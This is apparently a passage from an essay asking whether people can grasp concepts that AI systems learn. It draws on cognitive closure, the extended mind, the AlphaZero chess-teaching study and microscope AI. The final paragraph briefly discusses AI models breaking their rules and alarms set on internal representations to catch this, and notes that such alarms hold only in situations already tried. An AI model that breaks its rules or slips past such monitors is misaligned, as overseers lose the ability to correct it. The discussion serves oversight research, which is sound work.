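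Krenn has since become less confident. Krenn and Champion write that Krenn and his collaborators studied the machine-designed gravitational wave detectors for half a year without grasping the big picture, although they could explain parts of some designs. Krenn and Champion are uncertain whether people will ever fully understand such solutions the way a superhuman system does. They propose building a "Teacher AI" that would draw diagrams, run simulations and set exercises, so they evidently still expect people to learn a good deal. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) considers a possibility closer to Schwartz's view, that some discoveries will rely on new mathematics that AI systems can share with one another but can't explain to us.

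### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn defended the idea that human understanding has permanent limits in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He called a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never let it grasp that property. Monkeys, for instance, are presumably closed to electrons. McGinn argued that people are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. We observe consciousness through introspection, which doesn't show us the brain, and we never find consciousness when we examine the brain. He thought that the property was natural and that a different kind of mind might be able to grasp it.

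Saying that a concept is closed to people is a much stronger claim than saying they don't have it yet. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. In 1500, no mathematician in Europe had an adequate concept of √−1 yet. We can't easily tell which unfamiliar concepts are closed to us and which are just new, because people fail to grasp both kinds at first.

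The usual reply to McGinn is that people think with more than their brains. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a notebook can be part of the mind of someone who constantly relies on it. Even if that claim is wrong, writing extends what people can think through. Many children can multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper, which few people can do in their heads. Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry add in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) that people can state and use a theory without grasping it intuitively. Quantum mechanics is an example.

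Writing also has limits. In principle, anyone with enough paper could work out what a language model will write next, because every step is arithmetic. For PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model Google released in 2022, this would take about 17,000 years per word at one multiplication a second, and the person doing it still wouldn't learn why the word was right. To understand the model, people would need a description short enough to let them predict results without doing the whole calculation. Tools can help them find such a description if one exists. If none does, people can't in practice grasp the concept, even though they could follow each step of the arithmetic.

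### What the teachability filter shows

Before any grandmaster saw the concepts, the chess study tested whether each could be taught to a student network and kept only those that could. This may not be direct evidence against closure, but it did show that the remaining concepts apply to more than one position, since the student improved on examples it had never seen. According to Schut and colleagues, going through a small set of examples 50 times brought the student to a level on the concept that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of training by self-play.

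But the student, an earlier version of AlphaZero, already represented chess in much the same way as its teacher. It also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to different moves, while the grandmasters saw only AlphaZero's main lines. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that teaching an AI may be inherently different from teaching people. A person might be unable to learn a concept that passed the filter, or might easily learn one that failed.

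After training, the grandmasters did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. Even if every improvement was real learning, this would only show that people can learn some of the concepts that passed the filter, which are the small share that are easy to teach to a network. The history has the same selection problem, because only the teachable concepts became famous. The researchers could have learned more by also giving the grandmasters some of the concepts that the student network failed to learn.

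### How much grasp microscope AI would need

People who study a model can sometimes use what they find without understanding it. Carter mentions metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over more than 70 years, although nobody fully understands how it works. Doctors rely on trials instead. If a model identified such a drug, patients would benefit even if nobody understood why the model had identified it.

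A doctor who wants to use a model's concept herself needs at least working mastery, such as the ability to recognize a new sign of disease on a scan. That is enough if her patients resemble those on whom researchers tested the sign. If she also has to decide quickly, as a surgeon or a chess player does, she needs intuitive understanding. The history is least encouraging about this kind of understanding, although Go professionals seem to have improved their judgment by studying programs.

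Microscope AI as Olah proposed it requires more, since people would have to decide for themselves, even in situations the model's data did not cover. To foresee when a pattern will stop holding, they need explanatory understanding. Suppose a hospital starts to prepare blood samples in a way that breaks up DNA. Someone who knows why fragment lengths are linked to Alzheimer's, and not just that they are, can foresee that the test may fail and avoid trusting it for too long.

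Supervising a model calls partly for working mastery and partly for explanatory understanding. Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers can locate a representation, measure when it is active and test what changing it does, all without knowing what it means. They might find a direction that becomes active shortly before a model breaks its rules, and set an alarm on it. This would be a form of working mastery, and often useful, but they could rely on the alarm only in situations like those they had tried. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* notes that a model that predicts without explaining is harder to supervise, and that its limits are harder to map. Supervisors would need explanatory understanding of the concepts a model uses, including the ones peculiar to that model, to predict what it will do in a situation nobody has tried.
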